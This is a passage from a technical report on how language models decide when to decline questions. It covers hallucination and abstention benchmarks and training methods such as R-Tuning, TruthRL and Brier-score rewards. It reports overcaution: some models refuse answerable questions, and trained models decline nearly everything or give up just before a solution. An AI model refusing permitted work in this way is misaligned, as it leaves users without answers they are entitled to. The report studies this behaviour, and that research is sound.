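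The ranking of companies has also changed, so a company's reputation for caution may not hold for its next generation of models. In Artificial Analysis' launch announcement for *AA-Omniscience* (2025), Anthropic's models had the three lowest hallucination rates, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate was more than three times the lowest. A year later, Google's Gemini 4 models have the two lowest rates, and Anthropic's most accurate model answers about 90% of the questions.

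### Caution or good judgement?

Out of every hundred questions, Fable answers about 27 more than Carbon does, getting 9 more right and 17 more wrong. Carbon may be better at identifying the questions it would get wrong, or it may simply decline more questions of every kind. The published figures fit both explanations, because nobody knows how Carbon would have answered the questions it declined.

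Pan, Xu and colleagues (2025) propose a way to test whether models decline the right questions in *Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?*, published at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026. They first let a model answer or decline each question. Then they ask it the declined questions again, instruct it to answer, and mark the results. This shows how many refusals prevented a mistake and how many withheld a right answer.

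They use these counts to estimate the Refusal Index, the rank correlation between a model's probability of declining a question and its probability of getting it wrong. An index of 1 means the model is always more likely to decline the questions it is more likely to get wrong, and 0 means its refusals are unrelated to its mistakes. One run doesn't reveal these probabilities, so the researchers assume that both depend on hidden quantities that follow a joint bell curve, then find the correlation that best fits the counts.

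Here are two invented models. Each would get 60 of 100 questions right if it had to answer them all, and each declines 30.

| | Declined, would have been right | Declined, would have been wrong | Answered, right | Answered, wrong | Refusal Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declines at random | 18 | 12 | 42 | 28 | 0 |
| Tends to decline harder questions | 9 | 21 | 51 | 19 | about 0.59 |

Both models have the same refusal rate, but the second gives nine more right answers and nine fewer wrong ones.

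Pan and colleagues tested 16 models with an index of how well a model chooses when to decline. When they changed the instructions to make five of the models more or less cautious, refusal rates varied, relative to their average, about four times as much as the index did. Telling a model to be careful therefore makes it decline more often without making it much better at choosing when. The index also agreed closely with a method that takes far more computation, in which the researchers asked each question 100 times and counted the refusals.

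Accuracy explained only about a quarter of the differences between models' scores on the index, and model size was not strongly linked to the scores. The company that made the model mattered more. Claude 3.5 Haiku and Claude Sonnet 4 scored highest, while the Gemini, GPT-4.1 and GLM-4.5 models scored lower than their accuracy would predict. All of these models are old, and the reversal on AA-Omniscience is a reason not to assume that the pattern still holds.

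The Refusal Index ranks models less consistently than accuracy does, a weakness its inventors play down. They ranked models in eight test settings and measured how well the rankings agreed, on a scale from 0 to 1. Rankings by accuracy agreed at 0.87 and rankings by the index at 0.47, where random rankings would give 0.25. The index is more consistent than other measures once the researchers remove the effects of accuracy and refusal rate. Even so, a model that declines the right questions in one set may not do so in another.

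### Things that don't exist

Testers can also ask models about things that don't exist. For *PhantomBench*, Jung and Gonen (2026) invented more than 60,000 terms and names by recombining parts of real ones, such as "entermolecule chemistry" and the "Melbourne Screams Short Film Festival". They kept only those that never appeared in over two trillion tokens of text. They then asked 21 models whether each thing existed, what it meant, and when and where it arose. Any reply that supplied the information counted as a failure.

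The wording of the question made a large difference. The table gives the share of failures for some of the models.

| Model | Does this term exist? | What does this term mean? | Does this event, work or place exist? | What does its name refer to? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3% | 35% | 29% | 29% |
| GPT-OSS 20B, low reasoning | 4% | 55% | 5% | 62% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 33% | 87% | 48% | 86% |
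| Llama 3.1 8B | 14% | 26% | 7% | 8% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro almost always identified invented terms as fake when asked directly whether they existed, but it explained about a third of them when the question assumed they were real. It therefore had some of the knowledge it needed to decline but didn't use it. This doesn't explain its results on events, works and places, where it failed about as often on both kinds of question.

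Llama 3.1 8B has the lowest failure rate in the table, partly because it declines more readily in general. Jung and Gonen found that the models that declined most on invented things also tended to decline more on common, real ones. Training in a specialist field didn't reliably reduce failures. A medical version of Gemma 3 4B failed about half as often as the original on medical terms (47% against 90%), but a legal version of Mistral 7B failed more often than the original on legal terms (90% against 64%).

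Few people ask about invented things, such as a made-up festival, so the test matters mainly if it predicts how models behave on real but obscure subjects. It seems to, since refusal rates on invented things had a correlation of 0.76 with refusal rates on rare real things, compared with 0.32 for common real ones.

Some of the failures are debatable. One invented term, "levamisole dermatitis", includes the name of a real drug. A model could reasonably explain the term as a skin inflammation caused by levamisole, but that answer would count as a failure unless it was clearly presented as a guess.

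### Questions that nobody could answer

*AbstentionBench*, by Kirichenko and colleagues, covers a wider range of problems, with more than 35,000 questions from 20 datasets. Some questions have no known answer, rest on a false premise, depend on personal opinion or concern events after the model's training. Others lack necessary context or leave the user's intention unclear. The benchmark also includes answerable questions, so a model can't do well by declining everything.

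The researchers made some of the questions from mathematics and science tests. They took problems that gave some facts and then asked a question, and deleted everything before the question. A model that still answers with a number must have invented the missing facts or remembered the original problem.

The main score is the share of unanswerable questions on which the model abstains, where adding a caveat counts as abstaining. GPT-4o and Qwen 2.5 32B had the best averages. Scores ranged from nearly perfect on one set of questions with unknown answers to nearly zero on MediQ, a set of medical cases in which the model lacks information about the patient. Larger Llama models did hardly any better than small ones.

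A small model, Llama 3.1 8B, classified each reply as abstention or not, and agreed with human labels 88% of the time. Small differences between models therefore mean little, but classification errors can't account for the most extreme results.

Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models, DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B and s1.1, with the ordinary chat models they were built from. Reasoning training lowered abstention by 24% on average, even in mathematics and science, where it had made s1.1 more accurate. The models often expressed doubt while reasoning but still gave a definite final answer.

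These models date from 2024 and early 2025. A later comparison, *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026), covers reasoning models from six families and again finds them worse at declining than their ordinary versions. They reasoned at least as long on unanswerable questions as on answerable ones, but this reasoning didn't lead them to notice that something was missing.

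*Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) runs AbstentionBench on a small Qwen model and on a model trained to decline, using 8,220 prompts, 45% of them unanswerable. It also notes that the benchmark is limited because it sorts questions only as answerable or unanswerable. A question with a known answer that the model is likely to get wrong counts as answerable, so declining it is scored as a mistake. AA-Omniscience has the opposite limitation. All its questions have answers, so a model could do well on it and still tell a dog owner how much prednisone to give without asking what the dog weighs.

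### Documents and web searches

Businesses often have a model answer from documents they supply instead of from memory. *RefusalBench* (Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models detect when the documents don't support an answer. It starts with questions that leading models can answer and uses language models to damage the question or the text in one of 176 ways. For example, one original question was when the East India Company took control of India. The damaged version refers only to "the company", and the altered text mentions both the English and the Dutch East India Companies.

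The damage has three levels. At the lowest, a careful reader could still find the answer, so the model should give it. At the two higher levels, the model should decline and choose the right reason from a list of six, which includes ambiguity, contradiction and missing information.

With a single document, Claude Sonnet 4 did best, declining for the right reason 73.0% of the time. With several documents, its rate fell to 36.1%, and DeepSeek-R1 did best at 47.4%.

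These scores would be higher if any refusal counted. When a question asked for finer detail than a single document contained, models chose the right label only 8% of the time on average. But they answered only 6% of the time, and mostly declined on the grounds that information was missing, which a user might find a good reason. The failures with several documents are more serious. When the necessary information was missing, models answered 57% of the time with several documents, compared with 12% with one.

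GPT-4o had the opposite problem and declined too often. With a single document, it answered only 4.3% of the questions it should have declined, but it declined more than 60% of those it should have answered. Models that made fewer errors of one kind generally made more of the other.

A model that can search the web can also look for an answer instead of declining. In *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) gave nine models 1,188 questions, half of them unanswerable, with and without a search tool. Search raised the share of right answers on the answerable half from 55.5% to 68.8%, but lowered the share of correct refusals on the unanswerable half from 54.7% to 47.7%.

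Most of that second change came from Hermes3-3B, a small open model that declined correctly on 61% of the unanswerable questions without search and 28% with it. The other eight models lost only about 2.5 percentage points on average, and one of them, Kimi-K2, improved slightly. On answerable questions, those eight gained about 13 points. So for most of these models, search did far more good than harm, at least with equal numbers of both kinds of question.

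Search did the most harm on questions that lacked context, where the harm is also hardest to spot. One of these questions, "What is the capital of Georgia?", could mean the country or the American state. A search can easily return a page about Tbilisi that never mentions Atlanta, and the model then has a source for an answer to a question the user may not have asked. The models declined or asked for clarification on 28% of these questions without search and 22% with it.

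Jung and Gonen noticed that web search often helped commercial chatbots decline when asked about invented terms, probably because the search found nothing. Xie and colleagues likewise found that models declined more often when the search results showed that the question had no answer. Search seems to help when it returns nothing or a page that corrects a false premise, since either gives the model a reason to decline. It seems to help less when it returns a page that is merely on the right subject, because the model then has something to quote.

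### Chatbots in everyday use

Most of these tests use a developer interface, without the instructions and search tools that companies add to their own apps. *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, a 2026 report from the British fact-checking charity Full Fact, comes closer to what the public sees. The charity's staff asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks and marked the replies to 22 of them by hand. The questions ranged from simple facts to voter identification and support for asylum seekers. One of the five marking criteria, transparency, includes whether the chatbot communicates uncertainty.

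Many of the answers were accurate, and none repeated the main falsehoods on the sensitive topics. The common faults were smaller, such as presenting old information as current or giving one UK nation's rules as though they applied to all four.

Declining would have been the wrong response in such cases. Someone in Scotland who asks about a rule that differs from England's needs the answer with a short qualification. A test that sorts replies into right, wrong and declined has no suitable category for an answer that is true in England but false in Scotland.

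The title refers to another problem that a single run can't detect, which is that a chatbot may answer the same question correctly on Monday and incorrectly on Sunday. Its score on that question then depends on the day of the test. Twenty-two questions are too few to estimate how often this happens in general, but asking them daily shows whether it happens at all.

### Where the tests disagree

Only AA-Omniscience has results for the leading models of late 2026. The newest models in most of the other tests date from 2025, and the findings on these older models don't always agree.

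Kirichenko and colleagues report that models seldom declined questions they should have answered, while Muhamed and colleagues found in *RefusalBench* that GPT-4o declined such questions most of the time. The difference is probably due to the test material. The answerable questions in *RefusalBench* include some that the researchers had slightly damaged, and the model was given a list of reasons for refusing. Both would encourage a cautious model to find fault. GPT-4o's refusal rate was presumably much lower in ordinary conversation.

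Results on whether larger models are better at declining are mixed, so a buyer can't use size as a general rule. Larger models were no better in *AbstentionBench*. In *PhantomBench*, Qwen 3 improved up to 14 billion parameters but got worse at 32 billion. In *RefusalBench*, the larger Llama did about three times as well as the smaller one.

The evidence on reasoning is more consistent if one separates training from effort. Training a model to reason seems to make it worse at declining. Letting a finished model reason for longer has small or mixed effects:

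| Model | Change in reasoning | Effect on declining |
|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, with search | low to high effort | correct refusals fell from 46.6% to 45.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, with a document | up to 4,096 tokens of extra reasoning | correct refusals rose by less than 1 point |
| GPT-OSS 20B, meaning of invented terms | low to medium effort | failures fell from 55% to 41% |

The last result is less solid than it looks, because at medium effort GPT-OSS often ran out of space before answering, and Jung and Gonen excluded those cases. Once a user has chosen a reasoning model, changing its effort setting probably won't make it much better or worse at declining.

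### Long answers and agents

Nearly all of these tests grade one reply to one question, and in AA-Omniscience each correct answer is a single fact. But a chatbot's answer about tenants' rights might contain 20 separate claims. If each had a 95% chance of being right, independently of the others, the chance that all 20 were right would be 36%. Declining the whole question would withhold about 19 correct claims to avoid one wrong one. The model should instead leave out or qualify the doubtful claim, and a test with one-fact answers can't measure whether it would.

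A refusal may still contain false statements. Jung and Gonen read 64 replies in which models had correctly declined to explain an invented term or name. In 11 of them, or 17%, the model added something false about a related subject. The benchmark counts all 64 as successes.

Some newer tests penalise errors in longer work. In Harvey LAB-AA, which Artificial Analysis runs, agents draft legal documents and get no credit for a document with a serious invented claim. In AutomationBench-AA, agents carry out office tasks in simulated business software and score zero on a task if they break something they should have left alone.

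But an agent that does nothing also scores zero on both tests, so a doubtful attempt can't score worse than stopping. The answer threshold is therefore zero, as in tests that count only right answers. In a real office, deleting a customer's records is much worse than leaving a task undone. To reward stopping, the tests would have to give negative marks for damage or some credit for handing the task back.

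AA-Briefcase, a test built on business projects that last several simulated weeks, lets an agent call a tool to abandon a task if it concludes that the work is impossible, for example because a necessary file is missing. The instructions forbid using the tool "to escape difficulty", so an agent that can finish the task but doubts its result is supposed to submit it anyway. It can record its assumptions in a summary, but it can't ask anyone whether they are correct.

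## How are models trained to decline, and what do they lose?

Claude Fable 5.1 answers about nine in ten of the AA-Omniscience questions, while Gemini 4 Carbon fully answers fewer than two thirds. Training can produce differences of that size. A developer can show a model examples of "I don't know", reward it for declining, or reward it for stating its confidence honestly. Or the developer can train the model only for accuracy and then withhold its least certain answers.

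Nearly all of these methods lose some right answers, and a simple way to compare them is to count how many they lose for each error they avoid. A method that loses two right answers for each error avoided is worth using only if an error does more than twice as much harm as a right answer does good.

### Teaching by example

The oldest method starts by testing the model on questions with known answers. Where the model fails, the developer replaces the correct answer with "I don't know". The developer then trains the model on all the questions, with both the unchanged and the replaced answers, using supervised fine-tuning, which teaches a model to reproduce sample replies. The best-known method of this kind is R-Tuning, which Zhang, Diao and colleagues introduced in 2024. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* describes R-Tuning as training the model to give an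 answer and then write "I am sure" or "I am unsure", with "unsure" counted as declining. Some later papers instead use the name for training on "I don't know" labels.

Meta used a related procedure, knowledge probing, for its Llama 3 models. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, the company's 2024 report, describes how Llama 3 wrote factual questions about passages from its own training text, answered each question several times, and graded the answers against the passage. Nobody had to write the correct answers by hand, because the passages supplied them. If the answers were consistently informative but wrong, Llama 3 wrote a refusal, which Meta used as a training example.

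The rule for labelling a question "I don't know" implicitly sets how often a model must be right before it is trained to answer. In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) sampled 256 replies to each question and applied the label only if all were wrong. A question that the model gets right 2% of the time would almost certainly not be labelled "I don't know". If a developer samples only one reply, a question that the model gets right 70% of the time has a 30% chance of getting that label.

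The model can then start declining questions it could answer. The examples show it what to write, but nothing in the question shows that the model lacked the fact. It may learn to answer "I don't know" to certain subjects or phrasings, or just to give that reply often. The labels also describe the model before training, and training changes the model. *Know Your Limits* cites two studies in which this kind of training increased mistaken refusals, and another in which what the model learned carried over poorly to new subjects. In one of the studies, training only a small set of added weights reduced the problem.

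In an extreme case, Wei and colleagues used R-Tuning to train a model on CRAG, a set of factual questions, and tested it on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Before this training, the model solved 83.0% of the problems and declined 0.7%. Afterwards, it solved 2.4% and declined 91.3%.

The spread of refusals can't fully explain the drop in accuracy, because ordinary fine-tuning on CRAG's answers, which included no refusals, also cut accuracy on the mathematics problems to 16.3%. Learning to give short factual answers probably stopped the model from working through problems. The R-Tuned model may therefore have been right to decline many problems it could no longer solve, but its users would still have lost about 80 correct answers in every hundred.

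The loss of right answers was smaller on factual questions. Across four question sets that Llama 3.1 8B answered from memory, R-Tuning cut wrong answers from 53.1% to 33.5% and right ones from 32.1% to 19.9%, or about 0.6 right answers lost for each error avoided. Ordinary fine-tuning raised wrong answers to 75.2%, probably because training a model to state facts it doesn't know teaches it to invent them.

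### Rewards with three values

Reinforcement learning doesn't need labels that say which questions to decline. Rewarding only right answers teaches guessing, so the developer gives declining a value of its own. Suppose a right answer earns 1, a wrong one −1 and declining *r*. An answer with probability *p* of being right is worth

*p* − (1 − *p*) = 2*p* − 1

on average. Answering is therefore better than declining when

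*p* > (1 + *r*) / 2

Raising *r* from 0 to 0.3 moves the threshold from 50% to 65%. This is the same as raising λ from 1 to about 1.9 on the scale where declining earns 0 and a wrong answer loses λ, because λ = (1 + *r*) / (1 − *r*).

In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) tried several values of *r* on two small models, Granite-3.3-2B and Qwen-3-4B. The questions came from MedMCQA, a collection of four-option questions from Indian medical entrance exams, and the researchers added "I don't know" as a fifth option. Each cell gives the percentages of questions the model got right, got wrong and declined.

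| Reward for declining | Threshold | Granite 2B | Qwen 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 44.8 / 48.6 / 6.6 | 65.4 / 27.3 / 7.3 |
| −0.5 | 25% | 49.1 / 50.8 / 0 | 60.6 / 39.3 / 0 |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 46.4 / 46.4 / 7.0 | 60.0 / 33.3 / 6.5 |
| 0 | 50% | 15.0 / 6.0 / 78.0 | 55.7 / 27.0 / 16.0 |
| 0.3 | 65% | 0 / 0 / 100 | 48.0 / 10.3 / 41.0 |

With a reward of −0.5 for declining, the threshold is 25%, the chance that a blind guess among four options is right. Declining then never has a higher expected reward than guessing, and neither model declined. As the reward rises, both models decline more.

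Jha and colleagues conclude that moderate rewards reduce errors without a severe loss of accuracy, but the results for Qwen are less encouraging. With a reward of 0, it gave 9.7 fewer right answers per hundred questions than before training and made almost as many mistakes. With a reward of 0.3, it gave 17.4 fewer right answers and 17.0 fewer wrong ones. The test set had only about 100 questions, so chance could explain a gap of several points, but not the jump in Granite's refusals from 7% to 78%.

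Reinforcement learning can strengthen only the replies that a model already tries, and Granite almost never declined harder, open-ended mathematics problems. Training with a reward of −0.25 raised its accuracy from 46% to 66% but didn't teach it to decline. The researchers therefore fine-tuned it first on examples in which they had replaced a random 30% of the answers with "I don't know". After reinforcement learning with a reward of −0.5, this version got 35% right and 26% wrong. How much the method appears to lose depends on the baseline. Per 100 problems, this version gave 11 fewer right answers and 28 fewer wrong ones than the untrained model, but 31 fewer right answers and only 8 fewer wrong ones than the trained version that never declined.

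### Why a model can end up declining everything

After training with a reward of 0.3 for declining, Granite declined every question and Qwen declined 41%. A right answer scored 1 and a wrong one −1. Before training, Granite's answers averaged −0.04, so declining would have scored better even with a reward of 0. Qwen's answers averaged 0.41, more than the 0.3 for declining. A model that can't yet tell its good answers from its bad ones first learns whichever option scores better on average, which for Granite was declining.

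Once a model declines nearly everything, it has trouble recovering. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) analyses this collapse mathematically. In the simplest case, a model answers a question with probability *a*, and answering is worth *m* more than declining. The push that training gives towards answering is proportional to

*a*(1 − *a*)*m*

At *a* = 0.5 this is 0.25*m*, but at *a* = 0.01 it is about 0.01*m*, or 25 times weaker. Even if the model later becomes able to answer well, it rarely answers, so training rarely rewards it for answering. Many developers add a penalty that keeps the model close to its starting point, but its pull contains the same factor and fades too.

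A model that starts declining almost every question during training can still learn to answer the easy ones. In *Honesty over Accuracy*, Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) trained a small Qwen model on logic puzzles with penalties of up to 20 for a wrong answer. With a penalty of 10, the model declined 97% of the easy puzzles about a quarter of the way through training but only about 10% by the end, and it still declined almost all of the hard ones. With a penalty of 20, it declined every puzzle by the end.

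### One setting or several

*TruthRL* uses the simplest version of the three-valued reward: 1 for a right answer, 0 for declining and −1 for a wrong answer. Training compares each attempt's reward with the average for that question, so declining scores above average whenever wrong attempts outnumber right ones, which matches the 50% threshold.

When Llama 3.1 8B answered the four factual question sets from memory, TruthRL training cut its wrong answers from 53.1% to 20.5%, and its right answers fell only from 32.1% to 31.0%. The model answered about as many questions after R-Tuning (53%) as after TruthRL (52%), but only 37% of its answers were right, compared with 60% after TruthRL. On the school mathematics problems, the TruthRL model declined only 2.7% and solved slightly more than before training.

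Wei and colleagues also varied the reward for declining, this time with Llama reading retrieved documents.

| Reward for declining | Right | Wrong | Declined | Score if a mistake costs 1 | Score if a mistake costs 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% | 30.8 | −23.0 |
| 0 | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% | 37.2 | −1.6 |
| 0.5 | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% | 34.7 | 3.1 |

They conclude that a reward of 0 for declining gives the best balance. But they score the models by right answers minus wrong ones, which is what a reward of 0 trains models to maximize. If a wrong answer loses three times as many points as a right answer gains, the model trained with a reward of 0.5 scores better, as the threshold formula predicts.

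Mohamadi and colleagues draw the same conclusion from their own method, reinforced hesitation. They train a separate version of the model for each penalty λ and let the developer choose one. The figures below come from Qwen3.5-4B on 2,538 hard problems from MATH, a set of competition problems. The last column compares each version with the one trained at λ = 0.

| Penalty λ | Threshold | Right | Wrong | Declined | Right answers lost per error avoided |
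|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 88.5% | 11.4% | 0.1% | – |
| 1 | 50% | 87.6% | 6.3% | 6.1% | 0.2 |
| 2 | 67% | 85.8% | 6.1% | 8.2% | 0.5 |
| 5 | 83% | 81.8% | 5.2% | 13.0% | 1.1 |
| 10 | 91% | 62.9% | 2.8% | 34.4% | 2.9 |

The first errors are cheap to remove and the last ones are expensive. Raising the penalty from 5 to 10 loses 19 right answers per hundred and avoids 2.5 errors, or nearly 8 for each error. That is still worthwhile if a mistake really is ten times as bad as a right answer is good. (Some of the errors are matters of form. At λ = 0, 1.6 points of the 11.4 are replies in the wrong format.)

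Recalling facts was harder than solving problems. On MedMCQA, a smaller Qwen model trained with λ = 1 lost 18 right answers per hundred questions while avoiding 28 errors, or about 0.6 right answers lost per error avoided. With λ = 5 it answered only 7% of the questions but got 87% of those right. With λ = 10 it declined 99.6%. At that penalty a model should answer only if it is at least 91% confident, and none of the medical versions reached that accuracy even on the questions they answered. A model can detect that it is stuck while working through a mathematics problem, but it may get no such warning when it only half remembers a fact.

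### What the refusals withhold

To find out how many refusals were unnecessary, Mohamadi and colleagues gave the λ = 0 version, which almost never declines, the problems that each version usually declined. The λ = 1 version usually declined 154 of the mathematics problems, and the λ = 0 version solved only about a third of those, compared with 88.5% of all the problems. The λ = 1 version was therefore mostly declining problems that were hard for the model, but about a third were problems that the same model, trained differently, would have got right.

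The λ = 10 version usually declined 878 problems. The λ = 0 version solved 75% of them, so in that sense most of the refusals were unnecessary. Declining still made sense at that penalty, because about a quarter of the answers would have been wrong, and each wrong answer would have lost ten points. A model that could better tell which problems it would get wrong could have kept many of the right answers.

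Some of these losses happen because the model gives up early. In 72% of its attempts at a logic puzzle that the λ = 0 version always solved, the λ = 10 version followed the same line of reasoning, stopped just before the solution and declined. In a sample of 44 refusals, 59% mentioned time or effort, as in "This is taking too long". This wording was similar whether the refusal avoided an error or withheld a right answer, so a user can't tell from the stated reason whether to try again.

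Asking again after a refusal does help, though. When the λ = 1 version declined a logic puzzle, the researchers repeated the question until it answered, up to 64 attempts in all. Right answers rose from 77.5% to 92.5% and refusals fell from 19.5% to 0.5%, so wrong answers rose from about 3% to 7%. This added nearly four right answers for each new error. The gain was much smaller on the mathematics problems, where the model had declined fewer questions.

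### Rewarding an honest number

A developer can also train a model to give an answer and a number for its confidence, so that someone else can decide what to do with it. The difficulty is to design a reward that makes honesty the best policy. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, do this with the Brier score, the squared gap between confidence and outcome. If *c* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and *q* is the stated confidence, the reward is

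*c* − (*q* − *c*)²

For an answer with probability *p* of being right, the average penalty is *p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*², which simplifies to (*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*). The average reward is therefore

*p* − *p*(1 − *p*) − (*q* − *p*)² = *p*² − (*q* − *p*)²

The last term is zero only when *q* equals *p*, so the model does best by stating its true chance of being right. A model that is right 70% of the time earns 0.49 on average if it states 70%, and 0.40 if it states 100%. The remaining term, *p*², grows with *p*, so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

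Both parts of the reward are necessary. With the Brier term alone, a model could earn a perfect score by giving an absurd answer and stating 0% confidence. Replacing the Brier term with the logarithmic score, which also rewards honesty, would not work because its penalties are larger. An answer with a 50% chance of being right, stated with 50% confidence, would earn 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, less than the 0 earned by a deliberately wrong answer stated with 0% confidence.

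Damani and colleagues tested the reward on Qwen2.5-7B. One training set was HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both paragraphs from some questions so that the model would sometimes have good reason to be unsure. They then tested the trained models on six other sets of questions.

| Reward | Test | Right | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
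| Right answers only | HotpotQA | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| With the Brier term | HotpotQA | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 |
| Right answers only | Six other sets | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| With the Brier term | Six other sets | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

The model trained only for right answers was 63% accurate with a calibration error of 0.37, the same error it would have had if it had stated 100% confidence every time. Its AUROC was 0.50, so its stated confidence was no better than chance at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. Adding the Brier term corrected most of this and lowered accuracy by less than one point. On unfamiliar questions the calibration error was still 0.21, and the model sometimes gave high confidence to several contradictory answers to the same question.

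Much of the gain in calibration came from the reward itself. Asking the ordinary model to reason about its uncertainty before stating a number reduced its calibration error only from 0.37 to 0.34. When told to skip that reasoning, the model trained with the Brier term had an error of 0.09 and wrote less than half as much text.

Supervised examples also caused damage in a second experiment, on mathematics. The researchers first fine-tuned the model on 500 worked examples of uncertainty analysis, which raised AUROC on mathematics from 0.67 to 0.78 but lowered accuracy on other subjects from 50.9% to 43.8%.

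According to Mohamadi and colleagues, *Rewarding Doubt* (2026) builds on the same idea by training a model to state its confidence as a whole number from 0 to 10. They compared their own method, which trains a model to decline, with a model trained with the Brier term that declined whenever its stated confidence fell below the threshold for the penalty. The two had similar results at λ = 1. At λ = 10, the model trained to decline gave 62.9% right answers and 2.8% wrong ones, while the Brier model gave 42.7% and 2.6%.

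That large difference reflects how the researchers set the threshold as well as how they trained the model. They used 91%, which is the right threshold only if the stated numbers are accurate near that value. A developer could instead pick the threshold that scores best on marked answers, but the choice would be limited. Thresholds of 67% and 83% gave almost identical results, evidently because few of the stated numbers fell between them.

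### Deciding outside the model

A separate program can withhold a model's answers using any confidence signal, including the internal ones. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (October 2026) tests whether training a model to decline works any better. It compares the two methods when both answer the same share of questions, so a lower error rate can come only from better answers or better choices about which to withhold.

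The researchers tested three models on three sets of factual questions. On average, 84.3% of the questions that TruthRL's models declined were ones the original models would have got wrong. The researchers then left the original models unchanged and withheld the answers with the highest semantic entropy, which measures disagreement between repeated samples. Of those withheld answers, 84.6% were wrong. When they used token probabilities instead, only 59.5% were wrong. So TruthRL's models were no better at choosing what to decline than a filter based on semantic entropy, but reinforcement learning had also made them answer more questions correctly.

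The researchers therefore trained the models only to be accurate, then used a probe of the models' activations to decide which answers to withhold. The table shows the average share of given answers that were wrong. Each column fixes coverage, the share of questions answered, at the level of the method it names.

| System | At R-Tuning's coverage | At TruthRL's coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Model trained to decline by that method | 29.0% | 26.9% |
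| Original model with a probe | 24.8% | 31.5% |
| Model trained for accuracy, with a probe | 20.9% | 26.0% |

R-Tuning did worse than filtering the original model's answers. The advantage over TruthRL was small and came mainly from one reasoning model, Qwen3-8B. On the other two models, TruthRL was slightly better on average.

The stronger argument for an outside threshold is that a developer can change it instantly, whereas a model trained to decline has its coverage set during training. Retraining TruthRL with rewards of −0.5, 0 and 0.5 for declining changed coverage by less than five percentage points in eight of nine cases. Jha and colleagues found large changes, but they used four-option questions rather than open factual ones. A blind guess at an open question is almost never right, so for most such questions the model may either know the answer or have almost no chance of getting it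 right. Thresholds of 25% and 75% would then select nearly the same questions. With four options, the model's chance of being right often falls between those extremes, so moving the threshold affects more questions.

An outside threshold has its own drawbacks. Fitting a probe requires access to the model's activations and a set of marked answers. Semantic entropy took ten extra replies per question. Accuracy training can also weaken a model's confidence signals, as it did for Llama's token probabilities and semantic entropy, so the developer has to refit the probe afterwards.

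### Thresholds with a guarantee

A threshold that keeps errors to 10% on one set of questions may have done so by luck. Dong and Shinnou (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*, propose a way to allow for this. The developer marks a model's answers to held-out questions and tries a fixed list of thresholds. For each threshold, a standard formula gives an upper limit on the true error rate among the answers that pass. The developer then picks the threshold that lets through the most answers while keeping this limit below the target.

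Suppose the target is at most 10% errors, with 95% certainty, and the list has 20 thresholds. Each threshold gets a twentieth of the permitted 5% risk of failure, or 0.25%. If 500 marked answers pass a threshold, the simpler of the paper's two formulas adds a margin of

√(ln 400 / (2 × 500)) ≈ 0.077

so the observed error rate must be 2.3% or less. The other formula, which is exact for counts of right and wrong answers, allows about 6%. The guarantee therefore costs right answers of its own, because the developer must be stricter than the target. More marked answers shrink the margin.

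The proof assumes that future questions resemble the marked ones and that neither the model nor its settings change. It also requires the developer to fix the list of thresholds before seeing the results. The algorithm printed in the paper doesn't follow the proof. It takes its thresholds from the marked data and gives each one the full 5% risk, so a developer who copies it can't rely on the guarantee.

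Even a valid guarantee limits only the average error rate. If 90% of a chatbot's answers concern easy subjects with 1% errors, and 10% concern medicine with 41% errors, the overall rate is 5% and the system meets a 5% target. The guarantee also doesn't set a minimum share of questions that the system must answer. If no threshold passes, the method reports that it can't meet the target.

Another kind of guarantee limits unnecessary refusals. In *Statistical Early Stopping for Reasoning Models*, Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026) count phrases such as "impossible to determine" as a model reasons, and stop it when those phrases become unusually frequent. To set the limit, they run the model on answerable questions and record the highest frequency in each run. With 99 runs and a 5% target, the limit is the fifth-highest value recorded. A new answerable question of the same kind then has at most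 a 5% chance of triggering a stop. Setting the limit requires only answerable questions, but the researchers chose the phrases by comparing how models reasoned about answerable and unanswerable arithmetic problems. The method doesn't bound the error rate of the answers that get through. The researchers also note that users' questions often differ from those used to set the limit.

### Does it help to state the penalty?

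The easiest approach is to tell the model the penalty for a wrong answer. Mohamadi and colleagues gave 11 models from 2024 and 2025 a choice between answering and saying "I don't know", with penalties from 1 to 100 for a wrong answer. At a penalty of 100, a model should answer only if it is more than 99% sure. On 1,273 medical exam questions, none of the models declined any question at any penalty, although between 6% and 36% of their answers were wrong.

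Penalties raised the rate of declining more on harder questions. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, GPT-4o declined 4.9% of questions with no stated penalty and 20.8% with a penalty of 100. DeepSeek-V3's rate rose from 1.6% to 10.9%. In one arithmetic problem, DeepSeek-V3 noted that the question was ambiguous, weighed the penalty and wrote that "I don't know" was the safest reply, but then gave a wrong answer.

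Newer models respond somewhat better to a stated penalty. The four leading models that Kalai and colleagues tested in early 2026 all scored higher on SimpleQA when the question stated a penalty of 1. Stating a penalty can therefore change how often a model declines, but a developer can't count on it to produce the right threshold.

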